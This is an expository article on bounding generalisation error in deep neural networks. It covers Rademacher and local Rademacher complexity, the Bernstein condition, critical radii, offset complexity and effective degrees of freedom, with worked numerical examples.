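# Local Rademacher complexity and effective degrees of freedom as tools for bounding generalisation error in deep neural networks

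## What is being bounded, and the basic measure of complexity

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets by reducing the network's error on a set of examples. A trained network usually does somewhat worse on new data than on its training data. Researchers in statistical learning theory try to bound this difference in advance, using the number of examples and a measure of how flexible the set of candidate functions is. The standard measure, Rademacher complexity, tends to give bounds for deep networks that are far too large to be useful. Two related tools are designed to give smaller bounds. Local Rademacher complexity measures flexibility only near the function that training produces. Effective degrees of freedom count the directions that contribute appreciably to a layer's output, which may be far fewer than the layer's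 neurons.

### Networks, losses and two kinds of error

A feed-forward network with L weight layers computes

f(x) = W_L ρ(W_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x) … )).

The input x is a vector, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and the activation ρ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, ρ(t) = max(0, t). Layer l has width m_l, so W_l has m_l rows and m_{l−1} columns, where m₀ is the length of x. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of width 500 and ten outputs has L = 3 and 647,000 weights.

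A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores a prediction f(x) against the correct answer y. For example, squared loss is (f(x) − y)². Training uses n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), assumed to be independent draws from one unknown distribution. The training loss R̂(f) is the average loss over those examples, and the expected loss R(f) is the average loss over new data from the same distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, we can't compute R(f) exactly, so we try to bound it.

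The generalisation gap of a function f is its expected loss R(f) minus its training loss R̂(f). Its excess risk is R(f) minus the smallest expected loss that any function attains. For squared loss, the best function is the true regression function f₀, the mean of y at each x, and the excess risk of f is its squared distance from f₀, E(f(X) − f₀(X))² (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*). Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, instead define excess risk relative to the best function in the class under study, which leaves out any error that comes from the class being too small.

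The gap and the excess risk can be very different. Suppose the noise in y has variance 0.25, so that f₀ has expected squared loss 0.25. A network with training loss 0.05 and expected loss 0.40 has a gap of 0.35 and an excess risk of 0.15. A constant prediction might have training loss 1.24 and expected loss 1.25, which gives a gap of 0.01 and an excess risk of 1.00. A network that fits every noisy label exactly has a gap of at least 0.25, however small its excess risk is.

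A bound on the gap still helps with the excess risk. Write f̂ for the learned function and g for the best one. Then

R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)].

If f₀ has training loss 0.24 in the example, the three brackets for the first network are 0.35, −0.19 and −0.01, which add up to 0.15. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use this split to show that the difficulty is in the first bracket, the gap of f̂. The middle bracket cannot be positive if f̂ minimises the training loss over a class that contains g. The last concerns one function that does not depend on the sample, so it shrinks by the law of large numbers as the sample grows.

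### Why the bound must cover a whole class

Suppose we fix f before drawing the data and losses lie between 0 and 1. Then R̂(f) is an average of n independent numbers with mean R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, implies that the gap is below √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.012.

Training breaks this argument, because the algorithm picks f̂ for its low loss on these examples, so R̂(f̂) tends to be too low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, using arithmetic modulo 19, where the numbers run from 0 to 18 and wrap round. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Of the 361 linear functions a₁x + a₀, only f(x) = x fits. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, 19 fit, and each makes a different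 prediction at x = 0. This larger class can fit any three labels, so the fit is no evidence about a fourth point, whereas a line would fit three random labels only one time in 19. Ebtekar and colleagues also construct a second class of 361 functions around one of the fitting cubics. Its small size doesn't protect against overfitting, because the data were used to choose the class and the counting argument needs a class chosen beforehand.

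The usual remedy is to bound the largest gap in the class F of all functions that training might return:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≤ sup over f in F of [R(f) − R̂(f)],

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit of the largest values. Bartlett and colleagues call this step crude, but add that in many situations it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

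For a finite class, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function and add up the probabilities of failure. In Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' version, the largest gap is at most √(2 log(2|F|/δ)/n), where |F| is the number of functions. A computer that stores 647,000 weights at 64 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power 41,408,000 networks. With n = 10,000, the bound is about 76, although the loss never exceeds 1. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is no better than what is known without data.

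### Rademacher complexity

Counting treats two nearly identical functions as two. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the functions in a class can match pure noise. Take n points z₁, …, zₙ and toss a fair coin for each, giving signs σᵢ = +1 or −1. Find the function in the class G whose values correlate best with the signs, and average that best correlation over the coin tosses. The result is the empirical Rademacher complexity on the sample S:

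Rad_S(G) = E_σ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ).

Averaging over samples as well gives the expected complexity, Rad_n(G). A class with a single function has complexity 0, since the random signs average to 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1. The class that holds only the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 for n = 10,000.

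A second interpretation is closer to the goal of bounding generalisation error. The signs split the sample at random into a pretend training set and a pretend test set, and the supremum is the largest difference in total loss between the two sets over all functions in the class.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in these terms and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The bound now in standard use concerns the loss class ℓ∘F, the set of functions that take an example (x, y) to the loss ℓ(f(x), y). If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

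R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ 2 Rad_n(ℓ∘F) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The same bound holds with Rad_S, which depends only on the observed data, but with a larger confidence term, 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) states both versions. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence terms are 0.012 and 0.041 respectively. Rad_S is rarely computed exactly, because that would take a separate optimisation over the class for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns.

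The factor of 2 comes from an argument called symmetrisation, which Jiao and colleagues give in full:

1. Imagine a second, independent "ghost" sample of n examples. R(f) is the expected value of the average loss on it, so the largest gap is, on average, no more than the largest difference between ghost loss and training loss.
2. Each ghost example has the same distribution as its partner in the real sample. Swapping the two changes nothing on average, so a random sign σᵢ can multiply each difference.
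3. The supremum of a difference is at most the sum of two suprema, one per sample, and each has expected value Rad_n(ℓ∘F).

This bounds the average of the largest gap. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies and gives the confidence term.

The inequality also has a near converse. Bartlett and colleagues define the complexity with an absolute value around the sum, and show that the largest deviation between expected and training loss is then, on average, at least half the complexity, minus √(log 2/(2n)). So when the complexity is large, some function in the class has a training loss far from its expected loss, but it remains open whether training ever returns such a function.

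The contraction inequality then removes the loss. If ℓ changes by at most c times the change in the prediction (it is "c-Lipschitz"), then Rad_S(ℓ∘F) ≤ c Rad_S(F). *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) proves this one sign at a time. With the other signs held fixed, averaging over the last one gives an expression in two functions h₁ and h₂ that contains the difference of their losses at the last point. The Lipschitz property replaces this difference by c|h₁ − h₂|. Swapping h₁ and h₂ does not change the rest of the expression, so the absolute value has no effect, and the result is the original average with c times the prediction in place of the loss. The proof allows a different Lipschitz function at each point, which is necessary because each example has its own label.

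For squared loss with predictions and labels between −M and M, c is 4M. If the definition includes the absolute value, the constant doubles to 2c, but *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016) notes that most newer applications do not need the absolute value. The same paper extends contraction to functions with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores many categories.

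### A worked example: linear functions of bounded norm

Let F be the set of functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B, and suppose every input has length at most D. For given signs, the best w points along the vector Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is B/n times the length of that vector. Its expected squared length is Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms σᵢσⱼ average to zero, and this is at most nD². An average length is never more than the root of the average squared length. Therefore

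Rad_S(F) ≤ BD/√n,

a familiar rate that *TESLA* (2026), a paper on learnable activation functions, recovers up to a constant for a single neuron.

If B = D = 1, n = 10,000, and the loss is the absolute error capped at 1, which is 1-Lipschitz, then the complexity is at most 0.01. With 95% probability, every function in the class has a gap of at most 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032. This bound doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates, so it is the same for a million-dimensional input. It does depend on the norm, and increasing B to 10 raises it to 0.21. Halving the bound requires four times as many examples.

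Measured gaps of deep networks can follow the same rate. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) plots the gap of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, against the number of training images, n. A curve of the form constant/√n fits well, especially on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because the constant is chosen to fit the measurements, this is evidence only for the rate, not for any predicted size of the gap.

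### Eigenvalues and covering numbers

The linear calculation used only the total squared length of the inputs. The covariance matrix also shows how that squared length is split across directions. Here the covariance matrix is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the sample, without subtracting the mean. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared length of the inputs along direction j. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the inputs, so the bound above tightens to B√(Σⱼ μⱼ/n).

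Suppose two data sets each contain inputs of length 1 with 1,000 coordinates. In the first, all the eigenvalues equal 0.001, and the inputs spread evenly in every direction. In the second, ten eigenvalues are close to 0.1 and the rest are almost zero, so the inputs lie near a ten-dimensional subspace. The second problem looks much simpler, but the eigenvalues sum to 1 in both cases, so the bound on the complexity is 0.01 for both. Inside a network, a layer's activations take the place of the inputs, and they too can have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones.

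The covering number C(ε) measures the size of an infinite class at resolution ε. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. Five points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at ε = 0.1, and the p-dimensional unit cube needs 5ᵖ points if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, so the logarithm of the covering number, p log 5, is proportional to the dimension. By Massart's lemma, N functions with values between −b and b have complexity at most b√(2 log N/n). Applying the lemma to the covering functions, and adding ε for the error in replacing each member of the class with a nearby covering function, gives a bound for the infinite class. Dudley's chaining method improves this bound by combining covers at many resolutions.

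### Too large a class

Each of these methods gives large values for deep networks. The logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With 647,000 weights and 10,000 examples, the Massart term is above 11 even if each weight adds only 1 to the logarithm.

Bounds based on norms don't depend on the number of weights directly, but they include a product over layers. Bartlett and colleagues quote a bound of order √L·Bᴸ/√n for L-layer ReLU networks in which every weight matrix has Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) at most B. A 500-by-500 matrix that only rotates its input has Frobenius norm √500, about 22. With three layers at that norm and n = 10,000 examples, the bound is roughly 190 before constants. Some of the looseness comes from the complexity itself, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues expect to be close to 1 for large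 classifiers because such networks can fit random labels.

All these figures cover every function the network could compute. *Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates this from what the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, actually selects. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, had made a related objection to global averages, which include the whole class even though a learning algorithm will probably choose a function with small error and so use only a small subset. The global average also limits how fast the bound can shrink, because two constant functions are enough to keep the complexity at 0.8/√n, while the excess risk can fall faster than that. Restricting the average to functions within a small radius of a reference function can only lower it.

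In a network, the bound may also count capacity inside the layers that training doesn't use. For example, the class includes weights that use every direction of a 500-unit hidden layer, even if the trained network's activations lie mostly along a few dozen. It is hard to count only the region of the class and the directions that training uses, because both depend on the data, while the argument needs a class chosen in advance.

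## Restricting the complexity to functions near the learned one

We can shrink a fixed class in stages, since we can't choose a class around the learned function before seeing the data. Suppose a global bound shows that the learned function very probably has excess risk of at most 0.07. The functions with excess risk up to 0.07 form a smaller class, which depends on the unknown distribution but not on the sample, so the same argument applies to it. If this class has lower complexity, the new bound is lower, say 0.03, and defines a smaller class again. *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) uses this heuristic to motivate local bounds. Each repetition adds a little to the probability of failure, and after a few the bound stops improving.

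In practice one solves for that final level directly:

1. Form the class of excess losses, the differences between the loss of each function and the loss of the best function in the class.
2. Check that the variance of each excess loss is at most a constant times its expected value.
3. Find a function φ(r) that bounds the Rademacher complexity of those members whose L2 norm (the root of the expected square) is at most r. This restricted complexity is the local Rademacher complexity.
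4. Solve φ(r) = r². The solution r* is the critical radius.
5. Conclude that the excess risk is at most a constant times r*², plus a confidence term of order log(1/δ)/n.

### The Bernstein condition

Let f* be the function in F with the smallest expected loss, and let h_f(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f*(x), y) be the excess loss of f. The expected value of h_f is R(f) − R(f*), the excess risk relative to the best function in the class.

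The average of h_f over n examples typically misses its expected value by about √(v/n), where v is the variance of h_f. Localising therefore helps only if functions with small excess risk also have small variance. The Bernstein condition requires exactly this: for some constant B, every f in F satisfies

E h_f² ≤ B · E h_f.

Squared loss satisfies it if F is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and all prediction errors |f(x) − y| are at most 1. Factorising the difference of squares gives

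h_f = (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y).

The last factor lies between −2 and 2, so E h_f² ≤ 4 E(f − f*)². It remains to compare E(f − f*)² with the excess risk. Expanding the square around f* gives

R(f) − R(f*) = 2E[(f* − y)(f − f*)] + E(f − f*)².

The first term on the right cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from f* towards f would lower the expected loss. Because F is convex, the resulting function would still belong to F, which contradicts the choice of f* as the best function in F. Hence E(f − f*)² is at most the excess risk, and the condition holds with B = 4. The excess loss of a function with excess risk 0.01 therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, and this bound falls to 0.02 when the excess risk is 0.0001.

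Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, because averaging two networks generally takes a network of twice the width. Convexity is unnecessary if F contains the true regression function f₀, since the first term is then zero. Without either property, the condition can fail. Suppose F contains only the constants +½ and −½, and y is +½ with probability ½ + ε and −½ otherwise. The constant −½ has excess risk 2ε, but its excess loss is always +1 or −1, so the variance stays close to 1 however small ε is. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, −½ is the more common label in about 16% of samples, and training then picks the constant −½, which has excess risk 0.01. Choosing ε = 1/(2√n) for each n gives an average excess risk of about 0.16/√n, so no bound that holds for every ε can shrink faster than 1/√n for this class.

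For classification with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the condition depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose that at every x, one of the two labels has probability at least ½ + m and f* picks it. Wherever f disagrees with f*, the expected loss rises by at least 2m, while h_f² is 1. The condition therefore holds with B = 1/(2m), which is 5 for m = 0.1. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) states a weaker version for general losses, which replaces E h_f on the right with (E h_f)^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the decay of eigenvalues. Setting the excess risk equal to its typical fluctuation then gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)) for simple classes, from 1/√n at β = 0 to 1/n at β = 1.

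### Sub-root functions and the critical radius

The equation φ(r) = r² has exactly one positive solution, r*, if φ is sub-root and not zero everywhere. A function φ is sub-root if it is non-negative and non-decreasing, and φ(r)/r never increases as r grows. This limits how quickly φ can grow, so φ(r)/r² strictly decreases and equals 1 only at r*. The complexity φ(r) is therefore larger than r² below r* and smaller than r² above it. Because φ(r)/r never increases, φ(r) ≤ r·r* for every r above r*, so r* controls the complexity at all larger radii. In their 2005 paper on local complexities, Bartlett and colleagues write r for the squared radius. Their equation is then ψ(r) = r, and their condition is that ψ(r)/√r never increases, which explains the name "sub-root".

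The local complexity is sub-root if the class is star-shaped, meaning that it contains αg for every member g and every α between 0 and 1. For any pattern of random signs, let h be the member of norm at most 2r that correlates best with it. Then h/2 is also in the class, has norm at most r, and correlates half as well. Halving the radius therefore cannot reduce the complexity by more than half. If a class isn't star-shaped, adding all the scaled-down copies of its members gives its star-hull, which is only moderately larger.

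### From the radius to a bound

Two further tools turn the critical radius into a theorem. The first is Talagrand's concentration inequality. The confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality is the same however little the functions vary, whereas Talagrand's inequality takes their variance into account. Suppose every g in a class G has variance at most v and values in an interval of length 1. In the version that Bartlett and colleagues derive, with probability at least 1 − δ every g satisfies

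E g − (1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ) ≤ 4 Rad_n(G) + √(2v log(1/δ)/n) + 4 log(1/δ)/(3n).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and v = 0.01, the last two terms add up to 0.003, compared with 0.012 from McDiarmid's inequality.

This inequality requires a single limit on the variance for the whole class, but the excess losses have very different variances. Peeling handles this by dividing the class into shells, the first containing functions with norm between r and 2r, the second those between 2r and 4r, and so on. Dividing the functions in the k-th shell by 4ᵏ reduces their variances to at most r². By the sub-root property, the complexity of the k-th shell is at most 2ᵏφ(r) before division and φ(r)/2ᵏ after it. If we instead divide by 4ᵏ⁻¹ to account for the outer edge of each shell, the total over all shells is at most 4φ(r). The inner ball adds φ(r), so peeling increases the bound by only a factor of five, even with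 infinitely many shells.

Undoing the division multiplies the error for each function by roughly its variance over r², and by the Bernstein condition this is at most a small fraction of its own excess risk. Moving that fraction to the left-hand side gives the main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Let the excess losses have values between a and b and satisfy the Bernstein condition with constant B. Let φ be sub-root and at least B times the local complexity of the excess losses, with critical radius r*. Then for any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

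R(f) − R(f*) ≤ (K/(K−1)) [R̂(f) − R̂(f*)] + 704 K r*²/B + (11(b − a) + 26BK) log(1/δ)/n.

If f̂ minimises the training loss, the term in square brackets is at most zero and can be dropped, which leaves the bound in step 5. If φ also bounds the local complexity of the star-hull, the constants 704 and 26 decrease to 6 and 5, respectively.

The theorem combines several earlier ideas. Bartlett and colleagues report that Massart (2000) worked with differences from the best function and introduced the variance assumption. Mendelson (2002) gave a similar analysis for labels without noise and introduced the star-hull. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) computed local complexities from the data, but only for problems where some function has zero loss. Koltchinskii (2006) selects functions by their excess risk instead of their norm, and tracks the L2 diameter of the selected set separately. This approach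 also covers problems with several distinct best functions, where the diameter doesn't shrink to zero and the simple bound is no longer tight. Koltchinskii called the fixed-point definition much more practical than subtler alternatives in a *Rejoinder* (2007) to comments on that paper.

### A worked example: the unit ball of a kernel

A kernel method fits a linear function of a long, possibly infinite, vector of features computed from the input. Its unit ball contains the functions whose weight vector w has length at most 1. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, and wⱼ the component of w along direction j. The squared L2 norm of the function is then Σⱼ μⱼwⱼ², so the local class has two constraints, Σⱼ wⱼ² ≤ 1 and Σⱼ μⱼwⱼ² ≤ r². Dividing the second by r² and adding it to the first gives

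Σⱼ wⱼ² max(1, μⱼ/r²) ≤ 2.

The random signs produce a component along direction j with mean square μⱼ/n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the local complexity by

φ(r) = √((2/n) Σⱼ min(r², μⱼ)),

a formula that Bartlett and colleagues credit to Mendelson (2002). Directions with eigenvalues above r² contribute only r² each, while the others contribute their full eigenvalue.

Now let μⱼ = j⁻². About 1/r eigenvalues exceed r². Each is capped at r², so together they contribute about r to the sum, and the remaining eigenvalues add about r more. Therefore φ(r) ≈ 2√(r/n), and solving φ(r) = r² gives r*² ≈ (4/n)^(2/3). The global complexity uses the same formula without the cap, so the sum is π²/6, or about 1.64.

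| n | Global complexity | r*² | Eigenvalues above r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0054 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.00025 | about 63 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the global complexity by a factor of 10 and r*² by a factor of about 21.

We can also find r* without algebra by starting from a large radius and repeatedly replacing r² with φ(r). Starting from r² = 1 with n = 10,000, the successive values of r² are 0.0181, 0.0072, 0.0058, 0.0055 and 0.0054. The first step gives the global complexity, and each later step recomputes the complexity within the radius from the previous step.

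Localisation also distinguishes the two data sets from the previous section, whose inputs all had length 1. With ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and n = 10,000, r*² is 2 × 10/n = 0.002. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, it is 0.014, the same as the global value from this formula. A fast rate therefore needs both the Bernstein condition and decaying eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues above r*² is a rough version of the effective degrees of freedom.

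These figures describe only the rate, and the theorem's constants are much larger. If we scale the functions and labels in the j⁻² example so that prediction errors stay below 1, the theorem's bound at n = 10,000, with all constants included, is about 8, which is vacuous. The global complexity bounds the average excess risk by about 0.03. Replacing the theorem's constant 704 with 6 would lower the local bound to about 0.07. Bartlett and colleagues see no reason to think their constants are optimal.

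### Computing the radius from data

The function φ depends on the unknown distribution, but Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses only the sample. It replaces the expected complexity with the empirical one, measures norms on the training inputs, and centres the ball at f̂ instead of f*. For a kernel class, the eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix of kernel values, divided by n, replace the μⱼ. This version has the same rate, with larger constants. It requires F to be convex, so it doesn't apply directly to networks of a fixed size.

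"Local" sometimes refers instead to a ball around the trained weights whose radius shrinks towards zero. In *An Empirical Study on Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2019) use this construction to derive a penalty on the network's correlation with random signs, which they add to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer residual network from 93.95% to 94.34% with cross-entropy loss, and from 94.13% to 94.16% with hinge loss. The method does not solve a fixed-point equation or use a variance condition, so these small gains are not evidence for the fast rate.

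### Why the generalisation gap stays slow

The University of Washington slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* list a rate of 1/√n for most bounds and 1/n for local Rademacher complexity. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 1/n rate applies to the excess risk and the 1/√n rate to the generalisation gap. Even a single function chosen before seeing the data has a gap that fluctuates by about √(v/n), where v is now the variance of its loss, and no measure of complexity can remove this fluctuation. If this function is a classifier with a 10% error rate, then v = 0.09, and its training error typically differs from its expected error by 0.003 at n = 10,000 and by 0.0003 at n = 1,000,000.

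The gap of the learned function splits into three parts:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(f*)] + [R(f*) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − R̂(f̂)].

The theorem bounds the first bracket, the excess risk, by a constant times r*² plus the confidence term. It also implies a bound of the same order on the last bracket, the amount by which the training loss of f̂ is lower than that of f*. The middle bracket, the gap of the fixed function f*, fluctuates at order 1/√n unless the loss of f* has small variance. This fluctuation averages to zero over many training sets, so the average gap can shrink at the fast rate even though the gap on any one training set doesn't. Most of this noise cancels in the excess risk because it compares f̂ and f* on the same examples.

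Applying the theorem to the losses themselves leads to the same conclusion. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance no larger than its expected value, so the Bernstein condition holds with B = 1. The bound is then R(f) ≤ (K/(K−1)) R̂(f) + CK r*², plus the confidence term, where C is a constant and r* is now that of the loss class. With a training loss of 0.1 and K = 11, the first term is 0.11, and the extra 0.01 doesn't shrink with n. A larger K reduces this excess but increases the other terms. The best choice of K gives a gap between R(f) and R̂(f) of order r*√R̂(f) + r*². If r*² is of order 1/n, then r*√R̂(f) is of order √(R̂(f)/n).

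### Low training loss

If the training loss is zero, only the r*² term remains, so the gap shrinks at the fast rate. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) obtains such a bound from the global complexity alone. It assumes that the loss is non-negative and H-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most H times the change in the prediction. Squared loss has H = 2. The slope of such a loss is at most √(4H × loss), because a steeper slope would take the loss below zero before it could level off.

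A short heuristic leads from this fact to their rate. The contraction inequality bounds the excess risk by 2c Rad_n(F), where c is the largest slope of the loss. Near a good function the slopes are small, so replace c by √(4H R(f̂)). This gives R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 4√(H R(f̂)) Rad_n(F), and solving for R(f̂) shows that, up to constants and logarithms,

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ H Rad_n(F)² + √(H R(f*)) Rad_n(F).

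The full proof makes the argument rigorous by computing a critical radius for the functions with low training loss. For the linear class with complexity 0.01 and squared loss, the right-hand side is 0.0002 if some function in the class has zero loss and 0.0073 if the best function has loss 0.25. Srebro and colleagues call such rates optimistic because they are fast when the best achievable loss is small.

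An example similar to theirs shows that smoothness is essential here. Let the inputs be 2n perpendicular unit vectors, all equally likely, with labels ±1/√(2n) whose signs are unknown. A weight vector of length 1 fits every label exactly, but n examples reveal at most half of the signs. On the remaining inputs no method can achieve an average absolute error below 1/√(2n), so the expected loss is at least 0.35/√n. With squared loss, guessing zero on those inputs adds only about 1/(4n) to the expected loss. Srebro and colleagues also prove that, with noisy labels, the slower term is unavoidable for linear functions of bounded norm, even with squared loss. The example they use for this has about √n equally important directions, so its eigenvalues don't decay either.

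Large neural networks often reach a training loss near zero, which makes these rates attractive. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) takes advantage of this with a bound for smooth losses, for networks whose weights stay near their initial values. But squaring the complexity helps only when it is below 1, and the three-layer bound of 190 from the previous section becomes 36,100. Srebro and colleagues' theorem also includes a factor of log³ n, about 780 at n = 10,000, and a constant that they show only to be below 100,000.

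### When the Bernstein condition fails

The example with two constants shows that minimising the training loss over a non-convex class can be slow even with squared loss. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, change the estimator and replace the fixed radius with a penalty. Their offset Rademacher complexity is

E_σ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ [σᵢg(xᵢ) − c g(xᵢ)²],

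where c is now a positive constant. A large function may correlate well with the signs, but the squared term cancels the advantage, so there is no radius to choose and no equation to solve. For linear functions of p coordinates with no limit on the weights, the ordinary complexity is infinite. The offset complexity is p/(4cn) if the inputs span all p directions, or 0.00025 for p = 10, c = 1 and n = 10,000. For a finite class of N functions it is at most log N/(2cn), whereas Massart's lemma gives a bound of order √(log N/n).

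The penalty comes from a geometric property of the estimator. If f̂ minimises squared training loss over a convex class, every other member f of the class satisfies

R̂(f) − R̂(f̂) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))².

So if f̂ is far from f*, it must have a clearly lower training loss than f*, and this difference supplies the negative squared term. For a non-convex class, Liang and colleagues use the two-step Star estimator, which Audibert introduced for finite classes. It first finds the function with the lowest training loss, and then searches the line segments from that function to other members of the class. They prove the same inequality for the Star estimator with a factor of 1/18 on the right.

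In the example with two constants, the only segment contains every constant between −½ and +½, so the Star estimator returns the average label. Its expected loss is about 0.25, while the better of the two original constants has an expected loss of 0.495 at ε = 0.005. The estimator's excess risk relative to the original class is therefore about −0.245. For neural networks, the estimator would return a weighted average of two networks, and the guarantee assumes that both searches find the true minimum.

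Negative excess risk makes high-probability bounds harder to prove, because an estimator's very good results on some samples can offset bad results on others and keep its average excess risk small. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius, 2022) solves this problem for estimators that satisfy a geometric inequality of the kind above, called the offset condition. This is an assumption about the estimator, whereas the Bernstein condition concerns the class and the distribution. The confidence term in the resulting bound grows only with log(1/δ), without the term of order 1/√n that standard concentration arguments would have added. The paper also shows that its version of the offset complexity is never larger than the classical local complexity.

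Some form of curvature in the loss remains necessary. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, use offset complexity to claim a rate of 1/n for transformers. Their assumptions allow losses without curvature, such as absolute error, but the claim cannot hold for all such losses. Suppose every input is identical, so that a transformer with bounded weights can produce any constant a between, say, −½ and ½. With the labels from the two-constant example, the expected absolute error is ½ − 2εa, which is linear in a, so training picks one of the endpoints. With ε = 1/(2√n), it picks the wrong one about 16% of the time, and the average excess risk is again about 0.16/√n.

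## Counting effective degrees of freedom from eigenvalues

In the kernel example with μⱼ = j⁻² and n = 10,000, 13 eigenvalues were above r*². A plain count like this gives full weight to an eigenvalue just above the threshold and none to one just below it. The effective degrees of freedom are a smoother count. For a threshold λ > 0,

N(λ) = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

An eigenvalue of 9λ adds 0.9 to the count, an eigenvalue equal to λ adds 0.5, and an eigenvalue of λ/9 adds 0.1. Lowering λ raises the count. If T is the covariance matrix of the features, not centred, the same quantity is

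N(λ) = tr[T(T + λI)⁻¹],

where I is the identity matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. For the activations of a network's layer, T is the layer covariance. Suzuki (2017), in *Fast learning rate of deep learning via a kernel perspective*, assigns a kernel to each layer and applies this definition to it.

### From ridge regression to learning theory

The fractions μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) come from ridge regression, which fits a linear function by minimising

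(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

Ridge regression shrinks the weights by adding the penalty λ‖w‖². Along an eigenvector of the sample covariance with eigenvalue μⱼ, the ridge coefficient is the ordinary least-squares coefficient times μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ). The coefficient barely changes in directions where the input variance μⱼ is much larger than λ, and shrinks nearly to zero where μⱼ is much smaller. The effective degrees of freedom, N(λ), is the sum of these factors, so with no penalty it equals the number of coefficients.

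Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on C P*, used the sum of the shrinkage factors to estimate prediction error. For ridge regression, the estimate is the sum of squared training errors divided by the noise variance, plus twice the sum of the shrinkage factors, plus a term that doesn't depend on the ridge penalty λ. On a data set with ten variables, Hoerl and Kennard had recommended a λ between 0.2 and 0.3, but Mallows's plot suggested a value nearer 0.02.

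Takhanov's *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) traces the eigenvalue-based definition in learning theory to Zhang (2002), with further development by Mendelson (2003). Caponnetto and De Vito's *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2007) made N(λ) the central quantity in its analysis of kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a kernel's features.

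### How the count grows as the threshold falls

If only k eigenvalues are non-zero, N(λ) is always below k and approaches k as λ goes to zero.

Now suppose μⱼ ≤ Dj^(−β), where β > 1 and D is a constant. Each term of the sum is at most D/(D + λj^β), which decreases in j, so an integral bounds the sum:

N(λ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ D/(D + λx^β) dx = (D/λ)^(1/β) · (π/β)/sin(π/β).

The equality follows from substituting u = x(λ/D)^(1/β). The count therefore grows no faster than λ^(−1/β). *The Optimality of Kernel Classifiers in Sobolev Space* (2024) proves a lower bound of the same order for eigenvalues that decay exactly at the rate j^(−β). The last factor rises from π/2 at β = 2 to about 10 at β = 1.1, and grows without limit as β approaches 1.

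For exponential decay, μⱼ = e^(−j), the same method gives N(λ) ≤ log(1 + 1/λ).

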